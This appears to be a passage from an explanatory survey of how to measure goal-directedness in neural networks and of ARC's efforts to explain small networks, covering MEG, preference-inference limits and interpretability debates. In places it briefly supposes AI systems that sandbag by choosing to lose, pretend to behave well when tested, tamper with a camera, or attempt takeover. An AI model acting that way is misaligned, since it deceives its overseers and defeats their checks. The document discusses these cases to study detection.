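In one example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares in a row. It moves the way it steps with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so stepping right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If the ice changes so that the mouse slips the opposite way 75% of the time, stepping right succeeds only 30% of the time, and a mouse that has learned about the change will step left. By changing how one part of the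 world works and watching which decisions adapt, a researcher can work out which variables are decisions and which are the outcomes they serve. Unlike the comparison of agents and devices, this method doesn't count a system as an agent just because its behaviour is optimal.

By this definition, most trained networks are not agents by themselves, because their weights no longer change, but a network together with its training process is an agent. If developers retrained the maze network with the cheese in another corner, it would presumably learn to go there. That would show that the training process is directed at cheese, but not what the finished network, which is what people use, is directed at. A language model might count as an agent without retraining if it changes its plan when told that a tool now works differently.

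### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how well a goal predicts behaviour. They express the goal as a utility function U, which assigns a number to each outcome. For each level of success that an agent could reach, they take the most random policy that reaches it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible apart from the goal. For a single decision, this policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility), where β sets how strongly the goal influences the choice. Maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG, is then

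MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[Σ (log π_β(D | S) − log(1/n))]

Here π is the observed policy, π_β is the predicted one, D is the action taken in situation S, and n is the number of possible actions. The sum runs over all decisions, and E_π is an average over what the system does. The score measures how much better the goal predicts the actions than random guessing does. With two possible actions, it ranges from 0 to log 2, or about 0.69.

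If a mouse steps towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that step a probability of 0.8. The average log probability is then 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with −0.69 for guessing, so the MEG for cheese is 0.19. A mouse that always steps towards the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always steps away from it, because β can be negative.

In the next example, the same three squares have no ice, and the right-hand square is the corner. In training, the cheese is always in the corner, and three mice learn to step right. Each scores 0.69 for "reach the cheese" and 0.69 for "reach the corner", and no further measurement under these conditions can separate the two goals. Then the cheese appears on the left half the time. The first mouse still always steps right, and the second always follows the cheese. The third steps right when the cheese is on the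 right, but steps left only 70% of the time when the cheese is on the left.

| Mouse | MEG for cheese | MEG for corner | MEG for any utility over both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always steps right | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Follows the cheese | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Usually follows the cheese | 0.27 | 0.05 | 0.39 |

Moving the cheese makes it possible to tell the first two mice apart. The third mouse, which is the most like the maze network, is moderately directed at the cheese and hardly directed at the corner. A utility function that values both the cheese and the corner predicts its behavior better than one that values only one of them.

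### Who chooses the variables

Moving the cheese helped only because someone had thought of cheese and corner as alternatives and recorded both. An observer who recorded only where each mouse ended up would score the second mouse 0, although it finds the cheese most reliably. If the cheese always lay on a dark tile, "reach the dark tile" would score the same as "reach the cheese" until someone moved the cheese off the tile. Each such test separates only the goals that the experimenter has listed.

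Recording everything doesn't solve this. In the last column of the table, the utility function has two free values, one for each position of the cheese, so it can fit any mouse as well as prediction allows. A mouse that stepped left every time would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note that at the extreme, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They therefore treat a MEG score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides, and a low score may only mean that the important variable is missing.

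Their experiments show a similar ambiguity about how broad a goal is. In a 4 × 10 grid with a cliff along one edge, they computed the best policy for reaching a goal region and then enlarged the region. The policy's score for the true goal fell, since a larger region is easier to reach by accident. But its best score over a wide class of utility functions stayed high, because the policy always headed for the nearest squares of the region and a narrower goal predicted this behaviour well. The policy therefore scored higher for a goal that was more specific than the one it was optimal for.

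Means and ends are also hard to separate. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect some outcome only through an intermediate variable, it scores at least as high for that variable as for the outcome. If a mouse can reach the cheese only through a door, the goal "go through the door" will predict its behavior at least as well as "reach the cheese". This is useful for finding early evidence of a long-term goal, but it is a drawback when trying to determine which goal the mouse would keep if the door led somewhere else.

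In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. A mouse that heads for cheese could want this piece of cheese, any cheese, the protein in it or an end to its hunger, and each of these goals can be divided further. A second mouse makes the goal harder to identify. If the first mouse moves away from the cheese, the second can't tell whether it is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and modelling each mouse's beliefs about the other quickly requires too much computation. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of interacting agents.

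Rajcic and Søgaard see the same problem in methods that look inside a network. In one such method, researchers trained a classifier to recognise goal-directedness from activations, using networks trained with sparse rewards as the examples of goal-directed systems. The classifier can only generalise from the systems the researchers chose to label goal-directed. This is a fair point, but some goal attributions still predict behaviour better than others, however we define a goal. For example, "reach the corner" predicts the cheese-following mouse's behaviour no better than chance once the cheese moves.

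### Preferences that behaviour can't fix

Suppose an observer knows exactly what a system would do in every possible situation. Cheese and corner then come apart, but Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that the system's preferences still remain open. They describe a policy as the product of a reward function R, which says what the system wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions:

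p(R) = π

For any policy π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The proof takes one line, because the planner can ignore R and always return π. A mouse that always steps right could fit any of these descriptions:

| What it wants | How it chooses |
| --- | --- |
| To be in the corner | It takes the best step |
| To stay out of the corner | It takes the worst step |
| Nothing | It steps right regardless |

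Watching the mouse for longer won't help, because all three rows predict the same steps. People rule out the second row by assuming that creatures are roughly rational. But humans aren't fully rational, and Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned with machines that try to learn what humans want from human behavior. Without assumptions about the planner, such a machine can't rule out a reward function under which its loss would be at least half the largest possible loss.

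Choosing the simplest description that fits, as Occam's razor recommends, does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Any pair that fits can be used to compute the policy π, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of π itself. A pair in which the system wants nothing and always follows π is barely longer than that. Neither is a pair whose reward function gives 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else much longer. A sensible account of a person's preferences is longer, because it also has to specify which of their actions are mistakes. Reversing both the reward and the planner leaves the length about the same, so simplicity can't even determine whether someone wants a thing or wants to avoid it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people can infer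 one another's preferences because they share "normative assumptions" about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, which nobody could derive from observation alone.

### Whether the weights help

The theorem covers only behaviour, but a researcher with the weights can also examine the computation. She can rule out many descriptions by requiring the planner and the reward to correspond to real parts of it. Suppose the mouse's network computes a score for each square, and the mouse steps to the square with the higher score. If swapping the scores makes the mouse step the other way, the third row of the table is wrong, because the network's choice depends on how it evaluates the squares. If the network had simply stored "right", the mouse would still step right after the swap.

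The sign of the scores is harder to settle. A second network could store the negative of each score and step to the square with the lower number. One researcher might call these numbers costs and another might call them values that the network minimises, but the weights are the same either way. It seems reasonable to say that the names make no difference and that both networks are directed at the same square. That is a modest extra rule for interpreting networks, and it does not come from the weights.

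A network may also have no separate reward to find, as with the Sokoban network's preference for short routes. Cheese that is close in a straight line attracts the maze network even when the path to it is long. The network's goal may be cheese that is close in this sense, or it may be any cheese, with the network misjudging the distance. A complete account of the weights would show how straight-line distance affects the network's moves, but not whether that effect is part of the goal or an error in pursuing it. Access to the weights therefore narrows the set of possible goals, sometimes greatly, but identifying the goal still requires an assumption about what counts as a mistake.

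### What philosophers take a goal to be

Philosophers have long disagreed about how to attribute goals. Under Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, an observer treats a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and is justified if this predicts its behaviour well. On this view, no hidden fact decides between two equally predictive goals. MEG and the comparison of agents and devices both try to quantify Dennett's idea, so their dependence on an observer comes partly from it.

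Donald Davidson and David Lewis asked how an interpreter could start from nothing and work out what someone believes, wants and means. Davidson called this radical interpretation and, in 1973, allowed the interpreter only behaviour as evidence. In his 1974 reply, Lewis imagined a subject called Karl about whom the interpreter knows every physical fact, which is closer to the position of a researcher who has a network's weights. Both philosophers also relied on a principle of charity, roughly that the interpreter should interpret the subject's beliefs and actions as reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann show that assumptions of this kind are unavoidable.

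Another group of theories explains what an internal state represents by what the state is connected to. On Fred Dretske's informational theory, roughly, a state represents whatever it carries information about. On Ruth Millikan's, what it represents depends on the function for which evolution or learning selected it. Either theory can treat the 11 channels as representing the position of the cheese. But training selected them only on mazes where the cheese was at the top right, so their function could be to mark cheese or to mark cheese near that corner. The training history doesn't settle which, much as the behaviour in training didn't. Both theories also account for what the channels represent better than for the network's goal, since they don't yet explain why the network should go to that position.

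Defenders of non-conceptual content hold that a state can represent the world even if its owner lacks the concepts that someone else would use to describe it. For example, a person can see a precise shade of green without having a concept for that shade. A channel in the maze network is a plausible candidate for such a state, since it marks a place on a grid without needing a concept of cheese. "Without conceptual content" can mean that the network has a goal without having concepts, which may well be true. It can also mean that a researcher can identify the goal without using her own concepts, but the researchers used theirs in every experiment on the maze network.

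### Propositions and thought logs

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that researchers should try to recover a system's propositional attitudes, such as believing that it is hot outside or wanting it to be. Finding the concepts is not enough, because a system in which the concepts for killing and for humans are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Finding the proposition isn't enough either, because a system that believes a war has started is very different from one that has a war as its goal. The long-term aim is a thought log with entries such as the goal of winning a chess game and an 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win it.

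Existing methods are far from analyzing networks without human-nameable concepts, especially when the aim is to identify a goal. To train a probe for "there is a black tile on e4", researchers need positions in which they know whether the sentence is true. They have no such independent record of a network's goals. A sparse autoencoder produces an open-ended list of features, but most of these look like concepts, and it isn't clear that any of them represents a goal.

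Chalmers loosens the requirement by allowing "generalized" attitudes that need no mind, so that a thermostat can have the goal of 70 degrees. Their contents may be maps or sets of possible situations instead of sentence-like structures. Some may be impossible to express in any human language, in which case the log would need new notation. He also considers the objection that content depends on a system's surroundings. In Hilary Putnam's example, people on a distant planet use the word "water" for a different liquid that looks and behaves the same, so they mean something different by it even if their brains match ours. If goals work this way, they can't be identified from weights alone. Chalmers would either give the interpreter facts about the environment or fall back on "narrow" content, which depends only on what is inside the system, such as "the clear liquid around here". For the maze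 network, which takes a 64 × 64 pixel image as input, the narrow goal would be something like "reach whatever produces this patch of pixels".

### A goal written as a function over internal states

A goal could also be stated without words. Let h be the network's activations at some layer, and let U(h) be a number computed from them. The network has the goal U to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it maximises U. MacDermott and colleagues propose measuring goal-directedness this way in future work, so this is not yet a result.

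The main attraction of identifying a goal without conceptual content is that a program could do the search. Suppose the network of the cheese-following mouse has an activation that is 1 when the mouse and the cheese share a square and 0 otherwise. A program that tested many functions of the activations would find that this one predicts the mouse's behavior perfectly, even after the cheese moves, without being given the word "cheese" or a list of likely goals. It might also find a goal that no person had thought of. Researchers could track such a function through training and notice that it had changed before they knew what it meant.

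This method also has the triviality problem, though. Some activations encode the move that the network is about to make, and a function that assigns high value to those activations will predict any network perfectly. Someone has to exclude those activations, or penalise complicated functions and hope that the simplest one is right. Armstrong and Mindermann's result gives some reason to doubt that it will be.

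A function U over internal states describes what happens inside the network, whereas people mostly care about what happens outside it. If a picture of cheese switches on the same activation as real cheese, U is just as high in front of the picture. This is arguably an accurate account of the goal, since such a mouse would go to the picture. It may even be better than the word "cheese", which would lead people to expect the mouse to walk past. But to learn that pictures count, someone has to find out which inputs switch the activation on, because the formula doesn't list them. A developer who wants to know whether a system's goal endangers people also has to connect U to events in the world and, as with ARC's catastrophe detector, define which events are dangerous.

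### Alignment as a relation

A researcher who recovered a system's goal in full might still not know whether the system was aligned, because alignment is arguably a relation between a model, the people it serves and their circumstances. Suppose two people each ask an assistant to free up disk space, and it deletes an old folder for both. The first person has a backup, but the second only thinks he does. If the assistant received identical text in both cases, it performed the same computation, so studying that computation could not show that it helped one person and harmed the other.

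The objection still applies when all the facts about backups are known. To decide whether the assistant did what the second person wanted, someone has to weigh his request against its purpose, his false belief, and whether the assistant could have asked, and people may disagree about the answer. There are also many correct ways to simplify a computation, and the weights don't show which one keeps the distinctions that matter for alignment.

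One reply is that an explanation may only need to predict what the system will do in each set of circumstances, and people can then judge the result. In this case, it would predict that the assistant deletes folders without checking for a backup. This is a fact about the computation, and people can decide it is unacceptable without any theory of the assistant's goals. The reply works well for conduct that someone can specify beforehand, such as opening files without permission or taking an irreversible step without confirmation. It works less well for "does what the user really wants", because the user's wants are also hard to identify from behaviour, as Armstrong and Mindermann say.

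Predicting a system's behaviour without referring to its goals also has practical drawbacks. Chalmers grants that an explanation in terms of algorithms will often predict a system better than one in terms of goals, but adds that people may not be able to follow it, and that it doesn't give the system's reasons and can miss generalisations. For a maze-solving network, the description "It usually goes for the cheese, especially when the cheese is close" is inaccurate in many mazes, but it covers thousands of them in one sentence. A developer who knows which maze comes next can run the network on it without considering its goal, but if she doesn't know, she needs some account of what stays the same from one maze to another, whether or not she calls it a goal.

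## A 432-parameter network not yet explained, and the prospects for large models

Predicting what a network will do in unfamiliar situations requires an explanation that leaves out nothing important, whether or not one has a theory of the network's goals. ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, shows how hard such explanations are to find even for tiny networks. It is a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 weights, each trained on a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. The largest of these that it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. It has worked hard on one with 432 weights but has not explained it.

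### Surprise accounting

ARC treats an explanation of a network as a mechanistic estimate of how well it performs. ARC can grade the estimate by comparing it with random sampling, as in the matching sampling principle, or by surprise accounting, which measures in bits how much coincidence remains unexplained.

Suppose a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. If we expected it to guess, the chance of this was 1 in 2²⁰, so the result carries 20 bits of surprise. Now suppose someone checks five facts about the weights, each as likely to be false as true, and shows that all 20 correct answers follow from them. The five facts carry 5 bits of surprise and the answers add none, so the total falls to 5 bits. Checking the 20 answers one by one would leave the total at 20 bits.

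total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the result given the explanation

ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select the network. Nobody can measure that number exactly, but it can't exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights.

### Ten weights

The smallest network that ARC describes in detail has two hidden neurons and reads two numbers, x and then y. The second-largest of two numbers is the smaller one, so the network has to say which is smaller. After each number it updates its hidden state h, which starts at zero:

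new h = max(0, W·h + v·(the number))

A third set of weights turns the final h into two logits, one for each position.

ARC used its analysis to build a version by hand that is always right. When this version is given 3 and then 5 as input, its hidden state is (3, 0) after the first number and (2, 0) after the second. The logits are 2 and −2, so it outputs the first position, which holds the 3. For any inputs x and then y, its two neurons end up at max(0, y − x) and max(0, x − y), the same pair as in the six-weight network from the first section.

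The trained network occasionally makes mistakes. Its neurons switch on and off along lines that divide the input plane into six regions. In each region, the difference between the logits is a·x − b·y, where a and b are positive and vary from region to region. In four regions, the network is right as long as the larger coefficient is the correct one for that region. The other two regions contain the line x = y, and there a and b must be almost equal. They match to about 1 part in 2,048, so the network makes mistakes only in two thin wedges beside that line. Together the wedges take up about 1/(2π × 2,048) of a full circle. The inputs are Gaussian, which makes every direction equally likely, so the estimated error rate is about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. This estimate took a handful of operations, while estimating the rate by sampling would have taken tens of thousands of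 runs.

| What ARC checked | Surprise in bits |
| --- | --- |
| The sign of each of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights in W is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of a and b is larger in four regions | 4 |
| That a and b match to 1 part in 2¹¹ in two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

ARC thinks 40 bits plausibly matches the amount of optimisation that went into the network, because training probably had to make a and b almost equal. That comparison is loose, but the accuracy estimate doesn't depend on it.

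### Why checking every region stops working

This explanation is close to brute force because it goes through the linear regions one at a time. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and each extra number in the list makes a recurrent network deeper. The 432-weight network takes ten numbers as input. At 32 bits per weight, its weights take 13,824 bits to store, so an explanation that used one bit for each of 20,000 regions would be too surprising to count as full understanding. It would also take too much computation to compete with sampling.

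| Weights | Hidden neurons | Numbers in the list | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 99.99% |
| 32 | 4 | 3 | 98.5% |
| 432 | 16 | 10 | 95.3% |

For the 32-weight network, ARC found approximate symmetries that let one check cover several regions. The resulting estimate was roughly as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than it was for the smaller one. The analysis again led to a better network built by hand, which was 99.99% accurate.

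### Five neurons out of sixteen

ARC looked for neurons with recognisable roles in the 432-weight network, as most interpretability researchers would. Neurons 2 and 4 hardly depend on the others, and together they track the largest number so far. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one (or zero, if that is larger), and neuron 4 holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds it. For the list 3, 1, 5, their values go from (0, 3) to (3, 0) to (3, 2), and their sum is always the running maximum.

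Neurons 1, 6 and 7 build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the gap between the running maximum and the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the same gap but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest. Leaving one number out helps with this task because the maximum changes only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest becomes the new maximum. ARC built a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time.

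The trained network has only 16 hidden neurons, so it can't be using the same design throughout. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC has not matched them to neurons in the hand-built version. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. So ARC has a partial account of the network but no good estimate of its accuracy.

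ARC has made explaining the 432-parameter network a public challenge. A solution must estimate the network's accuracy as well as random sampling does with the same amount of computation. One run of the network takes about 2,900 multiplications, so sampling 10,000 runs takes about 29 million and estimates the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. Because a method that always returned 95.3%, the network's accuracy, would pass this test, ARC suggests adding enough noise to the weights to change the accuracy noticeably and averaging the method's squared error over many noisy copies. ARC would consider a solution a major research breakthrough.

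### Attempts by readers

One reader of ARC's post found that a simple formula closely fits four of the neurons. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared. The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this pattern and had not examined most of the other neurons.

Another reader, Keane, found that the network is always right when every input except the two largest is set to zero, so its mistakes come from interference by the other eight numbers. Keane also found that removing almost any neuron severely impairs the network, and that the network seems to encode its answer differently depending on which of the two largest numbers comes first. ARC asked whether these findings could be used to estimate accuracy, which would require deducing the correlations from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then worked out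 which neurons are active at each step for given positions of the two largest numbers, which reduces the network to a linear calculation. This is progress on explaining the mechanism, but it leaves out the interference that causes the mistakes.

In 2026 a commenter claimed to have solved the challenge by calculating the accuracy as exactly 0.953019, the same figure that sampling gave. The code is private and an AI model wrote the public summary, so nobody else can easily check the claim. The match is also odd because sampling would need more than 100 billion random lists to be reliable to six decimal places. If both figures came from the same smaller set of lists, the method would only have classified mistakes that sampling had already found. The summary also doesn't mention a test on noisy copies.

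### Two bets about large models

The commenter was replying to *Returning to ARC* (2026), in which Paul Christiano announces his return as ARC's executive director and argues for its approach. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he considers ARC's work the most promising single backup plan.

The plan depends on two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation. For example, simulated billiard balls might gather on one side of the table, or a search algorithm might succeed far more often than expected. Christiano argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the system well enough to predict the result. Neural networks are an obvious exception. Researchers can measure how often GPT-5.6 solves a certain kind of maths problem, but they can't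 deduce the rate from its weights. Christiano thinks neural networks differ from the other cases only in complexity, and that this bet is very likely correct.

ARC's view has an awkward test case in mathematics. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of 1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their places. Mathematicians widely believe the conjecture that one exists for every size that is a multiple of four, but ARC's researchers looked for a simple reason to expect this and found none. ARC's view therefore implies that the conjecture is false or that it has a simple explanation nobody has found.

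The other bet is that explaining a regularity is not much harder than finding it, and Christiano gives it less than even odds. Mathematicians found regularities by hand and could usually explain them the same way. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, now finds much more complicated ones, and ARC hopes that it can also find the explanations. The 432-weight network doesn't look encouraging, since such a network is easy to train but several people have failed to explain it. But those people worked mostly by hand, and the bet concerns an automatic method that doesn't exist yet. Christiano says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks as exhaustively as it wants.

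He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically, handling models trained on real-world data, and answering questions that can't feasibly be answered by sampling. Including smaller benefits along the way, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he thinks ARC has a good chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

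### What an explanation would say about goals

Readers asked Christiano what an explanation of a chess network would look like. He answered that it should predict how often the network beats a given opponent from a given position, with less computation than playing the games, but he doesn't expect it to teach anyone the rules of chess. If the network sometimes chose to lose, an estimator using this explanation would return a lower chance of winning in those games, without reporting that the network had stopped trying. The estimate would fall because an explanation of why the network wins has to include whatever makes it play well.

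Christiano would treat a takeover attempt the same way. Developers would ask for the probability that an investigation would find something horribly wrong, which should rise sharply when an attempt begins. This avoids having to identify the system's goal, but like ARC's catastrophe detector, it can't deal with harm that nobody would notice. Christiano accepts that such cases would need more philosophical work on how to refer to the causes of what people observe, not only to the observations.

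### Facts that have no explanation inside the network

A researcher who left ARC in January 2025 after losing confidence in the plan has published a detailed list of obstacles, and he puts the chance of the full plan working at about zero. His main worry is facts that a network learned from its data. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing in its weights explains those events. A method for explaining the network therefore has to take such facts as given. But if it can also take as given that the model behaves well when asked to, it will never detect that the model is only pretending.

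An explainer that searches too hard for deeper causes is also a problem. Suppose a model encodes the facts that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth but doesn't link them. An explainer rewarded for finding deeper causes might exhaust its computing budget rediscovering gravity, which the model doesn't use, and never reach the part of the model that matters for safety.

ARC has since changed its position and now aims to explain everything about a pure computation, accepting unexplained facts only about data from the outside world. A chess network's chance of winning after it loses its queen is a fact about a computation, so ARC would have to deduce it. For outside data, ARC would prefer the simplest facts that account for the model's performance. "Obama follows Barack" takes up very little of a model, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself.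 ARC also no longer plans to divide a budget among questions. A single explanation, the advice in the matching sampling principle, should cover them all.

These replies make the plan clearer and easier to prove wrong. They also make it more ambitious, as ARC admits, because the method must now explain every computation that training puts into the weights. ARC has done little work on separating facts about the world from facts about the computation, and plans to test this once it can explain networks in purely computational settings.

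The former researcher raised several other problems:

- A model's success may depend on a search engine or a person outside it. ARC would learn facts about these from data, and would still have to decide which ones to include.
- Explanations of human affairs often refer to goals. We expect food in a shop because competent staff want to stock it. For ARC's diamond-guarding system, "it wants the camera to show the diamond" would be true whether or not it tampers with the camera.
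- A developer may already have trained its base model before ARC's method is ready. An explainer that has to follow training from the start would then need the developer to train a new one.

### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Many interpretability researchers doubt that full explanation is the right target. Barez and colleagues list six orientations in the field, including pragmatic interpretability, which measures progress on specific safety-related tasks, and ambitious interpretability, which aims for a complete account of the mechanism.

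In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Neel Nanda, who led the grokking study described earlier, and his colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote that progress towards complete reverse engineering had been disappointing. They recommend starting from a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, choosing a task with measurable success, and trying simple methods before complicated ones. Their own work supports trying simple methods first, because linear probes did better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests. By this standard, a method that catches some bad behaviour in a current model is more useful than a complete account of a network that finds the second-largest number.

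ARC replies that the field has focused too much on partly understanding very complicated models, rather than fully understanding slightly complicated ones. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to explain these networks. Some defenders of basic research add that a young science shouldn't be judged by its usefulness, since Darwin's theory was progress before it helped anyone breed better crops.

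The two sides disagree more about what future systems will require than about current results. ARC concedes that interpretability has rarely beaten simpler methods on practical tasks, but hopes that partial success will be useful, for example by improving estimates of rare failures. A partial explanation can be enough if developers only need to catch and fix some failures. It offers much less protection against a model that behaves well whenever it detects a test, because the unexplained part of the model may be the part that causes the bad behaviour.

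### Sparser networks and automated explanation

Developers could also train networks that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. For simple tasks such as closing a quotation mark, the circuits they found were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. They could follow some of these circuits connection by connection. However, the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability. Larger sparse models offered a better trade-off between ability and clarity, but the researchers had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse training addresses a real difficulty, since dense connections also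 stopped ARC in the 432-weight network. It doesn't help with models already trained in the ordinary way, although the OpenAI team reported early results on using sparse models to explain dense ones.

AI systems could do more of the explaining. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 write a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, then tested how well the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations. Only about 1,000 descriptions scored 0.8 or higher, where 1 is a perfect prediction. Current models are far more capable, but a fluent label can still mislead, as did the one Gemini wrote for a subcomponent of the 67-million-parameter language model.

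Christiano expects AI to do an increasing share of ARC's technical work and is hiring someone to lead this effort. He also worries that AI systems will produce "slop", conceptual research that looks good in the short term but is hard to trust. A mechanistic estimate is easier to check than a written explanation, because anyone can compare its error with that of sampling on networks not used to develop the method. ARC has published five more trained networks of the same design as the 432-parameter network, and these could be used for that test.
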